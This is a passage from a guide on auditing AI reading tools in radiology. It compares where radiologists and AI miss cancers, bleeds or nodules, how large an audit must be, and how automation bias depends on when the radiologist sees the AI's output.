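1. Choose consecutive cases and establish the truth from a source outside both readers, such as a cancer registry.
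2. Record independent reads. The radiologist commits to an opinion before seeing the AI's output, and the AI runs as a fixed version at the operating point the hospital intends to use.
3. For people with the disease, count the cases that both readers found, only the radiologist missed, only the AI missed and both missed. Make a similar table of false alarms for people without it.
4. Break the tables down by lesion type, and by size or tissue density if there are enough cases.
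5. Put a confidence interval on the joint miss rate.
6. Repeat the audit after changes to the software, the imaging equipment or the threshold.

Without the outside source in step 1, the table would omit the joint misses. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, for example, the recalled women's medical records can confirm the cancers the readers found but can't show how many both readers missed.

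For step 2, a screening service can run the AI on stored images for which it already has the radiologists' opinions. It should use the first reader's own opinion, because the final result may also reflect a second reader's opinion or arbitration. It should also decide beforehand how to count a flag in the wrong place. I would count it as a miss, since the flag doesn't mark the cancer.

Here is a possible breakdown of the 1,000 cancers in the first example, using invented figures. The lesion types are masses, calcifications and distortions (areas where the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape).

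| | Cancers | Radiologist missed | AI missed | Both missed, if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masses | 600 | 90 | 60 | 9 | 15 |
| Calcifications | 200 | 40 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Distortions | 200 | 120 | 120 | 72 | 83 |
| All | 1,000 | 250 | 200 | 50 | 102 |

The expected joint misses add up to 85 when calculated separately for the three lesion types, compared with 50 when calculated for all cancers together. So differences in difficulty between lesion types explain 35 of the 52 excess joint misses. The other 17 must have another cause, such as differences in difficulty within each type.

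The AI caught 75 of the 90 masses the radiologist missed, but only 37 of the 120 distortions the radiologist missed. This hospital might use the AI for masses and calcifications and look for another way to find distortions. Amoei and colleagues similarly suggest using an AI only for the kinds of case where it and the clinicians tend to make different errors, and setting a stricter limit on joint errors where a mistake could cause serious harm.

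### How many cases the audit needs

Joint misses are only a fraction of all misses, and in screening, cancers are rare to begin with. If both readers miss 10% of the cancers in the audit, the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method, which works well for small counts) depends on the number of cancers as follows:

| Cancers in the audit | Joint misses | 95% interval for the joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
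| 50 | 5 | 4% to 21% |
| 200 | 20 | 7% to 15% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8% to 12% |

With 50 cancers, the hospital can't tell whether the readers miss one cancer in 25 together or one in five. Collecting 1,000 cancers would take about 58,000 women with 39 months of follow-up, at the cancer rate in the UK data from Kelly and colleagues. Most hospitals would have to pool their cases. They could instead collect extra cancers from a registry, as long as they don't select cancers because a reader found or missed them. Radiologists may read differently when a test set has an unusual number of cancers, so opinions from routine practice are better.

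Breaking the table down makes the counts even smaller. A hospital with 20 distortions can report them, but that is too few to draw conclusions from. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) found a similar problem in research comparing image-recognition models with people, where two influential sets of tests often had too little human data to show which models made errors most like people's.

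Showing that two readers' errors are nearly independent takes even more cases. Amoei and colleagues give a worked example in which the clinician and the AI are both wrong in 1.5% of 1,000 cases, about 2.1 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. They suggest, as an example, rejecting an AI if this ratio is above 1.2. But a pair with independent errors would pass this test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000.

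I think that test is too strict for most hospitals and less useful than measuring what the second reader adds. Two readers can be worth combining even when their misses are correlated. In the table by lesion type, the joint misses are twice the number expected, yet the AI catches 148 of the radiologist's 250 misses, or 59% (interval 53% to 65%). A hospital can weigh those cancers against the extra false alarms. Independence is still a useful benchmark, because a hospital that finds far more joint misses than expected has reason to look for a group of cases that both readers find hard.

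The audit measures only what the AI could add. Once radiologists can see its output, their own errors may change, so Amoei and colleagues recommend repeating the audit with clinicians using the AI.

### Repeat the audit when something changes

An update can make an AI more accurate but worse as a second reader. Suppose a new version misses 20 masses instead of 60, but 140 distortions instead of 120. Its total falls from 200 misses to 180. If the misses it shares with the human reader fall from 15 to 5 for masses but rise from 83 to 97 for distortions, the pair now misses 106 cancers instead of 102. The supplier could truthfully advertise an improvement, and only a new two-by-two table would show that the pair misses more cancers.

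Strigini and colleagues list other changes that could alter the results, including film quality, machine maintenance and software tuning. Readers may also grow complacent about the AI's marks or learn to spot its failures. Amoei and colleagues therefore recommend auditing samples from routine practice as well as after updates, and giving named people the authority to pause the AI.

After a software update or threshold change, a hospital can rerun the AI on the stored cases and compare the results with the radiologists' original reads. New imaging equipment requires new cases and new human reads, because the images may be easier or harder to interpret.

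## Compare the cases that humans and AI have missed

In three sets of breast cancers, an AI reader flagged between a quarter and a third of the cancers that a radiologist had missed on the same mammograms. The two also missed many more cancers together than they would have if their misses were independent, partly because some cancers were not yet visible.

### One radiologist and one AI on the same mammograms

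The Dutch data come from *AI as an independent second reader in detection of clinically relevant breast cancers*, which van Winkel, Peters and colleagues published in 2025. They ran the software Transpara on 42,236 mammograms from the national screening programme and followed the women for up to 52 months. Allegretto reports in *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening* that 580 of the mammograms belonged to women with cancer. Screening had found 291 of these cancers, 102 were interval cancers and 187 were found later.

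*Large Mammography Study Affirms Value of AI in Breast Cancer Detection* (Hall, 2025) reports a sensitivity of 46.9% for the first radiologist, 48.6% for the AI, 51.7% for two radiologists, and 60.2% for the first radiologist and the AI combined. The researchers had set the AI to recall about as many women as one radiologist, according to *AI Strengthens Population Breast Screening*, so it did not gain sensitivity by flagging more women.

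These percentages can fill a two-by-two table only if "combined" means that a flag from either reader counted. The recall figures fit that rule. The radiologist and the AI each flagged roughly 1,230 mammograms, and together they recalled 2,112, a total that would be hard to reach if a panel had been dismissing flags.

The UK figures from Kelly and colleagues allow the same calculation. Before arbitration, the first reader flagged 7.54 cancers per 1,000 women, the AI flagged 9.33 and the two together flagged 10.2. A third study, *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026), includes the whole table for 454 women in Seoul who had had cancer in one breast and later developed it in the other. The researchers counted a cancer as found by the AI only if the software marked the right place.

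| | Dutch screening | UK screening | Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 580 | 2,001 | 454 |
| Both found | 205 | about 770 | 205 |
| Only the AI found | 77 | about 310 | 66 |
| Only the radiologist found | 67 | about 100 | 38 |
| Both missed | 231 | about 820 | 145 |
| Both missed, if independent | 158 | about 520 | 85 |
| Miss correlation | 0.50 | about 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Radiologist's misses that the AI found | 25% | 27% | 31% |

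In the Dutch column, the radiologist missed 53.1% of the cancers and the AI missed 51.4%. If their misses had been independent, they would have overlapped on 27.3% of the cancers. They overlapped on 39.8%, which gives a correlation of 0.50 under the formula from the previous section.

The three columns agree closely, considering that they come from three countries and three AI products. The Seoul study also hints that the same cancers are difficult for both radiologists and AI. The software scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, and its median score was 80.9 for cancers that the radiologists had also found but 33.4 for those they had missed. Both medians were above the software's threshold of 10, but the second was much closer to it.

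### How many of the joint misses could anyone have seen?

Of the 231 cancers that both human readers and AI missed in the Dutch data, 222 were interval cancers or cancers found later. Some of those tumours were invisible or absent at screening, which inflates the correlation between human and AI misses.

The next table removes invisible cancers from the Dutch data, on the assumption that neither reader flagged any of them.

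| Interval and later cancers invisible at the screen | Both missed | Both missed, if independent | Miss correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 231 | 158 | 0.50 |
| One third | 135 | 88 | 0.39 |
| Half | 86 | 57 | 0.29 |
| 70% | 29 | 27 | 0.03 |

The answer depends almost entirely on the share of cancers that were invisible at the screen, which nobody measured in these women. In *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (2025), at least three radiologists reviewed the negative mammograms of 148 American women who developed cancer within a year. They classed 30% of the cancers as invisible at the screen, which suggests something like the second row. But many of the Dutch cancers appeared two or more years after the screen, so more of them were probably invisible. The Dutch team's own paper, quoted in Radiology Business' *AI as a second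 reader outperforms radiologists*, says 20–30% of cancers are visible in retrospect on earlier mammograms, which would put the correlation near the bottom row.

So 0.5 is best treated as an upper estimate. For cancers that a careful reader could have seen, the correlation might be 0.4 or close to zero. A hospital can narrow this down in its own audit by having radiologists look back at the mammograms where both the reader and the AI missed a cancer, mixed with normal ones so that they don't know which women had cancer. It can then calculate the correlation with and without the cancers that the radiologists still can't see.

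Leaving out the follow-up is worse, because it removes the cancers that everybody missed and makes the readers look independent when they may not be. Among the 291 Dutch cancers found at screening, the radiologist and the AI both missed 9, compared with 7 expected if their misses were independent, a correlation of only 0.05. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), a German study without long follow-up, reports almost the same result. The average radiologist missed 27 of 115 cancers and the AI missed 13. Both missed about 4 of the same cancers, compared with 3 expected.

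There is some direct evidence that cases hard for people are also hard for AI. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, had two radiologists separately draw a box around each cancer on Australian mammograms. The better of two AI models found 95.5% of the cancers where the boxes matched almost perfectly, but 90.8% where they matched poorly. The model also found 83% of the cancers that two screening radiologists had overlooked on an earlier mammogram, compared with 90% of the rest.

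Jiang and colleagues conclude that adding this model to double reading could catch over 82% of the cancers now overlooked, which looks far too optimistic. The model also flagged 89% of the cancers that the experts could not see at all on the earlier mammogram, so it was almost certainly reading the later mammogram, on which the programme had already detected the cancer. The study is therefore poor evidence of how many misses an AI would have prevented, though it is decent evidence that humans and AI find the same cancers hard to detect.

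### Replacing one of two radiologists

The comparison is different in a programme that already has two radiologists, because the AI replaces a reader who also catches misses. Kelly and colleagues modelled this by replacing the second reader with AI. The radiologist and AI together flagged 231 cancers that neither radiologist had flagged, but missed 40 that the two radiologists had caught between them.

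Most of the 231 cancers the AI found and the 40 it missed were worth finding. Kelly and colleagues class invasive cancers and high-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts as higher risk, and these made up 93% of the 231 and 88% of the 40.

The AI could have led to earlier diagnosis for at most 231 women. Neither radiologist had flagged them, so all were diagnosed later, with interval or next-round cancers. The AI marked the exact lesion in little more than half of the interval and next-round cancers it flagged. If the 231 are typical, it marked the right spot in about 125, and an arbitration panel might have dismissed some of those marks.

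The Dutch figures show the same pattern. One radiologist with the AI flagged 282 of the 291 cancers that double reading had found, so replacing the second radiologist with the AI would have missed 9. The radiologist and AI also flagged 67 of the interval and later cancers, compared with 9 for two radiologists. Overall, the replacement would have detected a net 49 more cancers, with 868 more recalls.

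Of the 61 interval and later cancers that the Dutch AI flagged, 57 (93%) were invasive by the time of diagnosis, compared with 67% of the cancers found at screening. Hall and Radiology Business both report the invasive share as about 27%, but that is the difference between the two percentages. The comparison makes the AI look slightly better than it should, because these tumours had months or years to grow before diagnosis.

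### The overlap changes with the threshold

All these tables describe an AI at one operating point. Kelly and colleagues chose theirs using images taken around 2016, and it proved far too sensitive in live use at two London services.

After about two weeks, they made the threshold stricter to try to keep the AI's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. The AI then flagged 6.7% of women at one service but still flagged 10% at the other. The first reader flagged 4.7% at both.

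The AI told cancers from normal mammograms as well in live use as in the old data, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98 per breast in both. But its scores had shifted upwards, probably in part because of newer scanners. In the older data, the AI flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of scanner and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor from the same manufacturer. The radiologists, meanwhile, were recalling fewer healthy women than before.

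This drift can mislead anyone who watches only the joint misses. When scores creep up, the AI flags more cases, including more of the cancers that radiologists miss, so it appears to complement them better. But it also raises many more false alarms. Once the threshold is corrected, the AI no longer flags some of those extra cancers. A retrospective audit should therefore always report the joint miss rate alongside the AI's recall rate, and a service should expect the joint miss rate to change whenever the recall rate does.

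The live phase could not show what happened to cancers that both the human readers and the AI missed. It included 73 cancers and three months of follow-up, and most interval cancers take longer than that to appear.

### Which breast cancers each side misses

Compared with AI, radiologists have the most trouble with invasive lobular cancer, which tends to spread through the breast in thin strands instead of forming a lump. The clearest comparison comes from the German study, in which two radiologists and Transpara read the mammograms of 15,356 women. Neither radiologist saw the AI's results or the other's, and a conference reviewed every case that any of the three had flagged.

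| Type of cancer | AI found | Average radiologist found |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive lobular | 13 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Distortion, without calcifications | 33 of 36 | 24 of 36 |
| Invasive, up to 1 cm | 36 of 39 | 28 of 39 |
| Luminal A-like | 53 of 59 | 40 of 59 |
| Triple-negative | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were luminal A-like, a type that responds to hormones and usually grows slowly. Four of the nine were purely lobular. Triple-negative cancers, which lack the three receptors that the main targeted drugs act on, are more aggressive.

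Two other studies, using different software, had similar results for lobular cancer. In Seoul, lobular cancers made up 8 of the 66 that only the AI found and 1 of the 38 that only the radiologists found. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, 6 of the 15 cancers that at least one first-reading radiologist missed were lobular, compared with 2 of the 8 that the AI missed. Each count is small, but similar results with products from three companies are less likely to be a coincidence.

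The evidence on aggressive cancers is much weaker. Lehnen and colleagues warn that AI may miss triple-negative cancers, but their comparison depends on two cancers out of 12. RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* describes a larger Korean study that found nearly the opposite. A commercial AI missed 14% of 1,097 invasive cancers and did worst on those with hormone receptors. Sung Eun Song, who led the study, says triple-negative cancers tend to form more solid shapes, which makes them easier to detect. A hospital should not assume that different AI products will do worst on the same subtype.

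Breast360's *Study Identifies Factors that Lead to AI-missed Breast Cancers* reports that radiologists looked back at 154 cancers the Korean AI had missed and judged that 95 (62%) had shown enough to act on. It lists overlapping dense tissue as one common reason for the misses. Radiologists had also missed about a third of the cancers that the AI missed, but human readers still contributed by catching the other two thirds.

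The size of the missed cancers is harder to interpret. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 cancers that an AI missed with 11 that human readers missed. The median size was 9 mm for the cancers the AI missed and 21 mm for those the human readers missed. Kelly and colleagues likewise found that the AI's advantage over radiologists was greatest for tumours of 20 to 30 mm. These findings might suggest that radiologists should look out for small cancers and leave large ones to the AI.

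In the German table, however, the AI found more of the small tumours than the average radiologist did. Both results can be true. A list of an AI's misses will contain many small cancers because they are hard to detect, and radiologists may miss even more of them. To divide the work by type of lesion, a department needs both readers' detection rates for each type, not just a description of one reader's misses.

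Sometimes the readers differ because they have different information. Kelly and colleagues' AI uses only the four current images, while radiologists also compare them with any earlier mammograms. At a woman's first screen, when there are no earlier mammograms, the AI recalled 7.1% of women and the first reader 11.8%, and the AI found slightly more cancers. At later screens, the AI still found more cancers but also recalled more women. One way radiologists can complement the AI is by spotting changes since earlier examinations, which the AI would not learn to do from more training on single examinations.

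Jung and colleagues found that 68% of the women whose cancers only the radiologists detected had kept the treated breast, compared with 41% of those whose cancers only the AI detected. They suggest that radiologists are better at reading tissue distorted by surgery. This explanation is less convincing because the new cancers were in the other breast, where scarring from the first operation should not have hidden them.

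### Lung nodules and bleeding in the brain

In *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* (Watanabe, Morisaka and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists and two commercial AI products looked for 353 lung nodules and masses on the CT scans of 102 patients. The radiologists found 90.4% and 94.3% of them, and the AI products found 89.2% and 80.2%. The radiologists also made fewer false marks, with 1.6 and 3.6 per scan compared with 5.3 and 8.0 for the AI products.

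The researchers then looked for features that made each reader more likely to miss a nodule. The less sensitive radiologist more often missed faint, hazy "ground-glass" nodules and nodules beside blood vessels or in lung filled with fluid or pus. This radiologist's odds of detecting a ground-glass nodule were about a fifth of the odds for a solid one. The other radiologist had no clear weakness. The weaker AI more often missed nodules in patients who had at least ten, as well as masses of 3 cm or more, which a person would rarely overlook.

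Watanabe and colleagues describe these as distinct weakness profiles, which is mostly fair. But one radiologist and the better AI both had trouble with nodules near the centre of the lung. Their odds of detecting these were 0.40 and 0.35 times their odds of detecting nodules further out. The other radiologist's results tended in the same direction. If a hospital paired either radiologist with that AI, many of the nodules that both missed might be central. The finding about patients with many nodules also rests on only six people, who supplied 138 of the 353 nodules.

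Even when a human and an AI have different weaknesses, we need paired counts to work out how many nodules the pair would miss. A Swedish study provides such counts for bleeding inside the skull. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three products on 3,902 emergency head CTs. A first reader, usually a trainee, had already read each scan, and a specialist had read it again within a few days. The first readers had missed 24 of the 176 confirmed bleeds.

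| | Product A | Product B | Aidoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeds missed by the AI | 68 | 64 | 17 |
| Missed by the first reader and the AI | 18 | 21 | 7 |
| Expected if independent | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Miss correlation | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Scans falsely flagged by the AI | 105 | 94 | 39 |

Aidoc, the most accurate of the three products, found 17 of the first reader's 24 misses. Product B found 3, and product A found 6 by these counts, although another table in the paper gives 3. All three shared more misses with the first reader than chance predicts, so the excess also occurs outside mammography. In theory, a less accurate AI can complement a reader better if it misses different cases. But products A and B each missed over a third of all bleeds, and their misses did not differ enough from the first reader's to make up for that.

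The specialist found 16 of the 24 bleeds and Aidoc found 17. Both found 11, only the specialist found 5, only Aidoc found 6, and both missed 2. In this hospital, the AI would therefore have found more bleeds even after a second human reading. The specialist missed none of the bleeds that the first reader had found, which suggests that the second reading was not independent.

These results make the pairs look somewhat better than they would be in practice. Järlevi and colleagues assumed that a radiologist would accept every correct flag from the AI and dismiss every false one. Also, nobody re-examined the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three products had passed as normal. A patient whose bleed all five missed was therefore counted as healthy, and the real number of joint misses may be higher.

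### Duplicate or complement?

These AI readers partly complement radiologists, but that doesn't mean they will catch most of what radiologists miss. Only the two weaker products for brain bleeds may come close to duplicating the radiologist, and a perfect duplicate would add nothing. The data also don't support the stronger claim that people and AI fail on different cases, because in all three breast studies the AI missed at least two thirds of what the radiologist missed.

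A second radiologist often repeats more of the first reader's misses than the AI does. In the UK data, the first reader missed about 1,130 cancers. The second reader flagged roughly 120 of those and the AI about 310. The comparison is not quite fair to the second reader, who could see the first reader's opinion at four of the five services. Many of the AI's flags were also in the wrong place, and arbitration would remove some of the rest. Even so, the gap is wide enough that an AI reader can plausibly add more than a second human reader.

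All of this applies only to target findings. Watanabe and colleagues told their radiologists to mark only nodules, so a widened aorta that all four readers missed would not have affected anyone's score. Järlevi and colleagues removed patients with tumours from their head CTs to keep the data uniform, so their results can't show whether a reader looking for blood overlooks a tumour. The German screening study found one non-target finding, a metastasis from a lung cancer, but the researchers left it out of the analysis.

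## Decide when the human sees the AI's output

The two-by-two tables in the last section assume that neither reader sees the other's result. Seeing the AI's output can change what a radiologist misses, partly through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when it is wrong. For example, a radiologist may take an image without marks as a sign that nothing is there. A department can show the output from the start, on request, after the radiologist has committed to an opinion, or never. The choice affects how much the AI helps, how long each reading takes and how often the radiologist also misses a cancer that the AI missed.

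### What computer marks did to readers in the early 2000s

In 1998, the FDA approved the ImageChecker, a type of computer-aided detection (CAD) software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. In a British trial, 50 film readers judged 180 mammograms with and without the ImageChecker's marks. On average, the marks did not significantly change the readers' sensitivity or specificity.

The trial included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes a harder test with 60 mammograms. Thirty of them showed cancer, and the software had missed 20 of those. Twenty readers saw the mammograms with CAD, and 19 others saw them without it.

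| Correct decisions | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers with a mark in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 normal mammograms with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 normal mammograms with no marks | 94% | 88% |

The researchers could not randomly assign readers to the two groups, and the CAD group recalled fewer women in every row. Differences between the readers may therefore explain some of the gap. But the gap was 9 points for correctly marked cancers and 25 points for unmarked ones, so the missing marks probably caused some of the harm. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible. Excluding those six, readers found 33% of the unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it.

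In earlier evaluations the software had placed about two marks on each case, most of them false, so a mammogram with no marks stood out. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers sometimes searched these mammograms less carefully. They also suspect that some readers saw the cancer but decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it, which can happen even after a full search. The researchers had told readers to look at the films before the marks, so that instruction alone was not enough to protect them.

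Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, looked beyond the original trial's average result to see how CAD's effect varied by reader and cancer. They ranked cancers by how many readers missed them without CAD, and readers by how well they told cancers from normal mammograms. CAD raised detection of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 less accurate readers, but lowered detection of the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 points among the six most accurate. That is about 32 extra detections in 1,980 readings and 13 lost in 90.

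The software had correctly marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the hardest ones, so it helped least with the cancers that the best readers were most likely to add.

The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers chose where to divide the groups after seeing the results. Readers picked for their high scores would tend to score lower on a repeat, with or without CAD. But with CAD, the six best readers fell to about 26% on the hardest cancers, below the others' unaided score of 29%, and regression to the mean would not explain a fall that large. The result comes from only 90 readings, so it is a reason to look for such effects elsewhere but not a reliable estimate of their size.

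### When a modern AI misses the cancer

The best recent test is *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026). Ten readers from England's NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read them again with marks from Lunit's software. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers and falsely marked 14 of the 20 normal mammograms.

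The readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on the cancers that the AI missed. Their eyes also settled on fewer places, dropping from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second. That 6% drop seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half their detections. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it, as Alberdi's group had suspected 22 years earlier.

The readers handled false alarms better. On normal mammograms with false marks, specificity rose from 21% to 39%. An example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests why. The AI put three marks on a normal mammogram, two with a suspicion score of 35% and one with 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall without AI, but only two did with it. Those marks are false positives in the study, but a low score also indicates that the spot is probably harmless.

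Both results could also have arisen if the readers simply recalled fewer women in the second session, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. The session without AI always came first, so the design cannot rule this out.

The effect on the joint miss rate could be large. Suppose an AI misses 200 of 1,000 cancers. If radiologists read without seeing its output and find 71% of those 200, the AI and the radiologists both miss 58. If the radiologists see the output and find only 39%, both miss 122. The joint miss rate rises from 5.8% to 12.2%, even though the AI's accuracy hasn't changed.

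To offset those 64 extra misses, the AI's marks would have to raise radiologists' detection rate by 8 percentage points among the 800 cancers it does mark. An AI that misses 400 cancers would have to raise detection of the other 600 by 21 points.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) found what looks like an even bigger effect. The study gave 27 radiologists suggestions from a pretend AI, which was right on the first ten mammograms and wrong on 12 of the next 40. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. But every reading came with a suggestion, so these gaps combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

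### Better accuracy from a narrower search

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) also tracked readers' eyes in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, but reached a much more favourable conclusion. Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. Half of the mammograms were cancer cases.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.93 | 0.97 |
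| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s |

The changes in sensitivity, specificity and reading time were not statistically significant, but the other changes were. Radiologists spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, a pattern Gommers and colleagues call a more efficient search.

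This is compatible with Taib's result. If the AI usually marks the right place, looking there will improve accuracy on average, even if it makes a cancer elsewhere harder to find. Gommers says in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) that a low AI score probably reassured radiologists and let them move faster through clearly normal cases. That reassurance does harm when the AI gives a low score to a cancer.

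### Test sets contain too many cancers and too many AI errors

Two thirds of the mammograms in Taib's study and half of those in Gommers's showed cancer, but in the UK screening data from Kelly and colleagues, fewer than one woman in 100 had a cancer detected at screening. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), points out that people miss more targets as targets become rarer. A radiologist who has just cleared 200 normal mammograms may be more willing to accept an AI's negative result than one who expects cancer in half of cases.

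Taib's readers also saw far more AI errors than they would at work. This exaggerates the total harm, but it could hide how much people come to trust an AI that is nearly always right.

In the UK data, the AI marked as normal about 76 of the 876 cancers that the human readers found at screening. If seeing that result had made the readers lose the same proportion of detections as in Taib's test, about 45%, they would have missed about 34 of those cancers. The AI also flagged about 282 interval and next-round cancers. Recalling about one in eight of those women would have made up the loss. So concurrent reading could find more cancers overall even if automation bias were as strong as Taib found.

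A lung pathology trial shows how much the harm from AI assistance depends on the AI's error rate. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. In 12 of these, pathologists lost accuracy by adopting its error. Those 12 are 0.2% of all assisted readings but 10% of the readings in which the AI was wrong.

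A department running its own test can separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the test set. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, kept the original decisions from routine screening and had radiologists double-read a set in which half the women had cancer, first without AI and then with it. Comparing the routine decisions with the first re-read shows the effect of the test set, and comparing the two re-reads shows the effect of the AI.

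### 117,063 scans in routine use

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied what happened when a large health system installed an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. It covered 117,063 CT scans and 389 radiologists. The AI moved scans with a suspected clot to the top of the queue and marked them with an orange alert. Other scans got a grey indicator.

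Radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. Independent reading could produce almost the same figures, so they don't show that the radiologists deferred to the AI's negatives. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a clot, and the AI finds 88 of them and raises 17 false alarms. A perfect radiologist who never saw the AI's output would agree with 84% of its positives and 99% of its negatives.

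Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot tell whether the radiologists had learned that the AI was usually right or had started checking less carefully. Radiologists disagreed with 2% to 3% of the AI's negative results throughout, so there is no sign that they became more willing to accept those.

Death rates did not change noticeably after the rollout, and the average time from order to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours although the number of scans grew by 16%. That is mildly reassuring, but the study compares the AI with the radiologists' reports and has no independent record of who had a clot, so it cannot count the clots that both missed. Repeat scans resolve only a few cases. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot and the AI had not, and the patient was scanned again within 30 days, the radiologist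 and the AI agreed in 54% of cases that the repeat scan showed no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

### Four times to show the output

| When the radiologist sees it | Reading time | Likely gain | How an AI miss becomes a human miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | Similar or shorter | Draws attention to lesions | The radiologist searches unmarked areas less, or dismisses an unmarked lesion |
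| On request | Longer only when used | Helps with findings that the radiologist doubts | A negative answer settles the doubt wrongly |
| After committing to an opinion | Usually longer | Adds lesions after a full search | The radiologist withdraws a correct finding |
| Never | Unchanged | None unless someone compares the results later | No direct route |

Showing the output from the start is popular because it is quick. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of lung nodule studies, found that this saved 11 seconds per CT scan, while showing the output after the radiologist's own reading added 78 seconds, though neither difference was statistically significant. In a randomised trial of fetal brain ultrasound, *Deep learning system improved detection efficacy of fetal intracranial malformations*, the median time per image was 6 seconds without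 AI, 7 with AI from the start and 11 with AI afterwards.

Readers also take longer when the AI makes more marks. In Taib's test, the median reading took 25 seconds when the AI marked nothing and 34 seconds when it made four or more marks. A supplier that lowers the threshold to avoid misses may therefore use up the time the AI was meant to save.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested the extreme version by requiring nine radiologists to look at the AI's marks before the original brain scan. Average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds and sensitivity rose from 88% to 97%. Among the three least experienced readers, sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, but specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a drop that was not statistically significant. All the AI errors the researchers selected were false marks, so the experiment provides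 little evidence about AI misses. The readers' comments are more worrying, because many assumed the company had tuned the software for high sensitivity and were not much concerned about what it might miss.

There is less evidence about showing the output on request. This approach should disturb the radiologist's search least, because many images will be read without the output. But radiologists can only ask about a case that makes them hesitate, so the AI would do little for lesions they never noticed. Use would also vary among radiologists. In the lung-artery study, some hovered over about 8% of the AI's alerts and others over about 45%. Gommers's readers switched on the AI's markers themselves, and RSNA reports that her group is now comparing output on request with output that appears at once.

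Showing the AI's output only after the radiologist has committed to an opinion keeps it from influencing their initial search. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a review of lung nodule studies, found two that compared this order with showing the output from the start. Sensitivity was about 2 percentage points higher when the AI came second. This order can take longer, but it may not have to. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found that 19 veterinary radiologists spent no more time on X-rays when they had to make a provisional decision before seeing the AI's findings.

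If the radiologist never sees the output, an AI miss cannot change the radiologist's reading. The AI then helps only if someone acts on its flags later, for example in arbitration. Readers who know that an AI will check their work could still become less careful, so a service should track the readers' detection rate alone as well as the combined rate of reader and AI.

If a department wants AI mainly to catch misses, the best default is to show the output after the radiologist has committed to a reading, or to keep the two readings separate if it has enough staff to review disagreements. A clinic with one radiologist per scan and a long queue may reasonably show the output from the start. It should then measure how many cancers its radiologists find when the AI has marked nothing, because that number can fall even as overall accuracy rises.

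### Committing first is not enough on its own

The most direct test of having radiologists commit to a reading before seeing the AI's output showed little benefit. In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. Without telling them, the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on the standard scale of suspicion. When the AI's advice came first, the radiologists followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When it came after their own reading, they changed a correct answer to the wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

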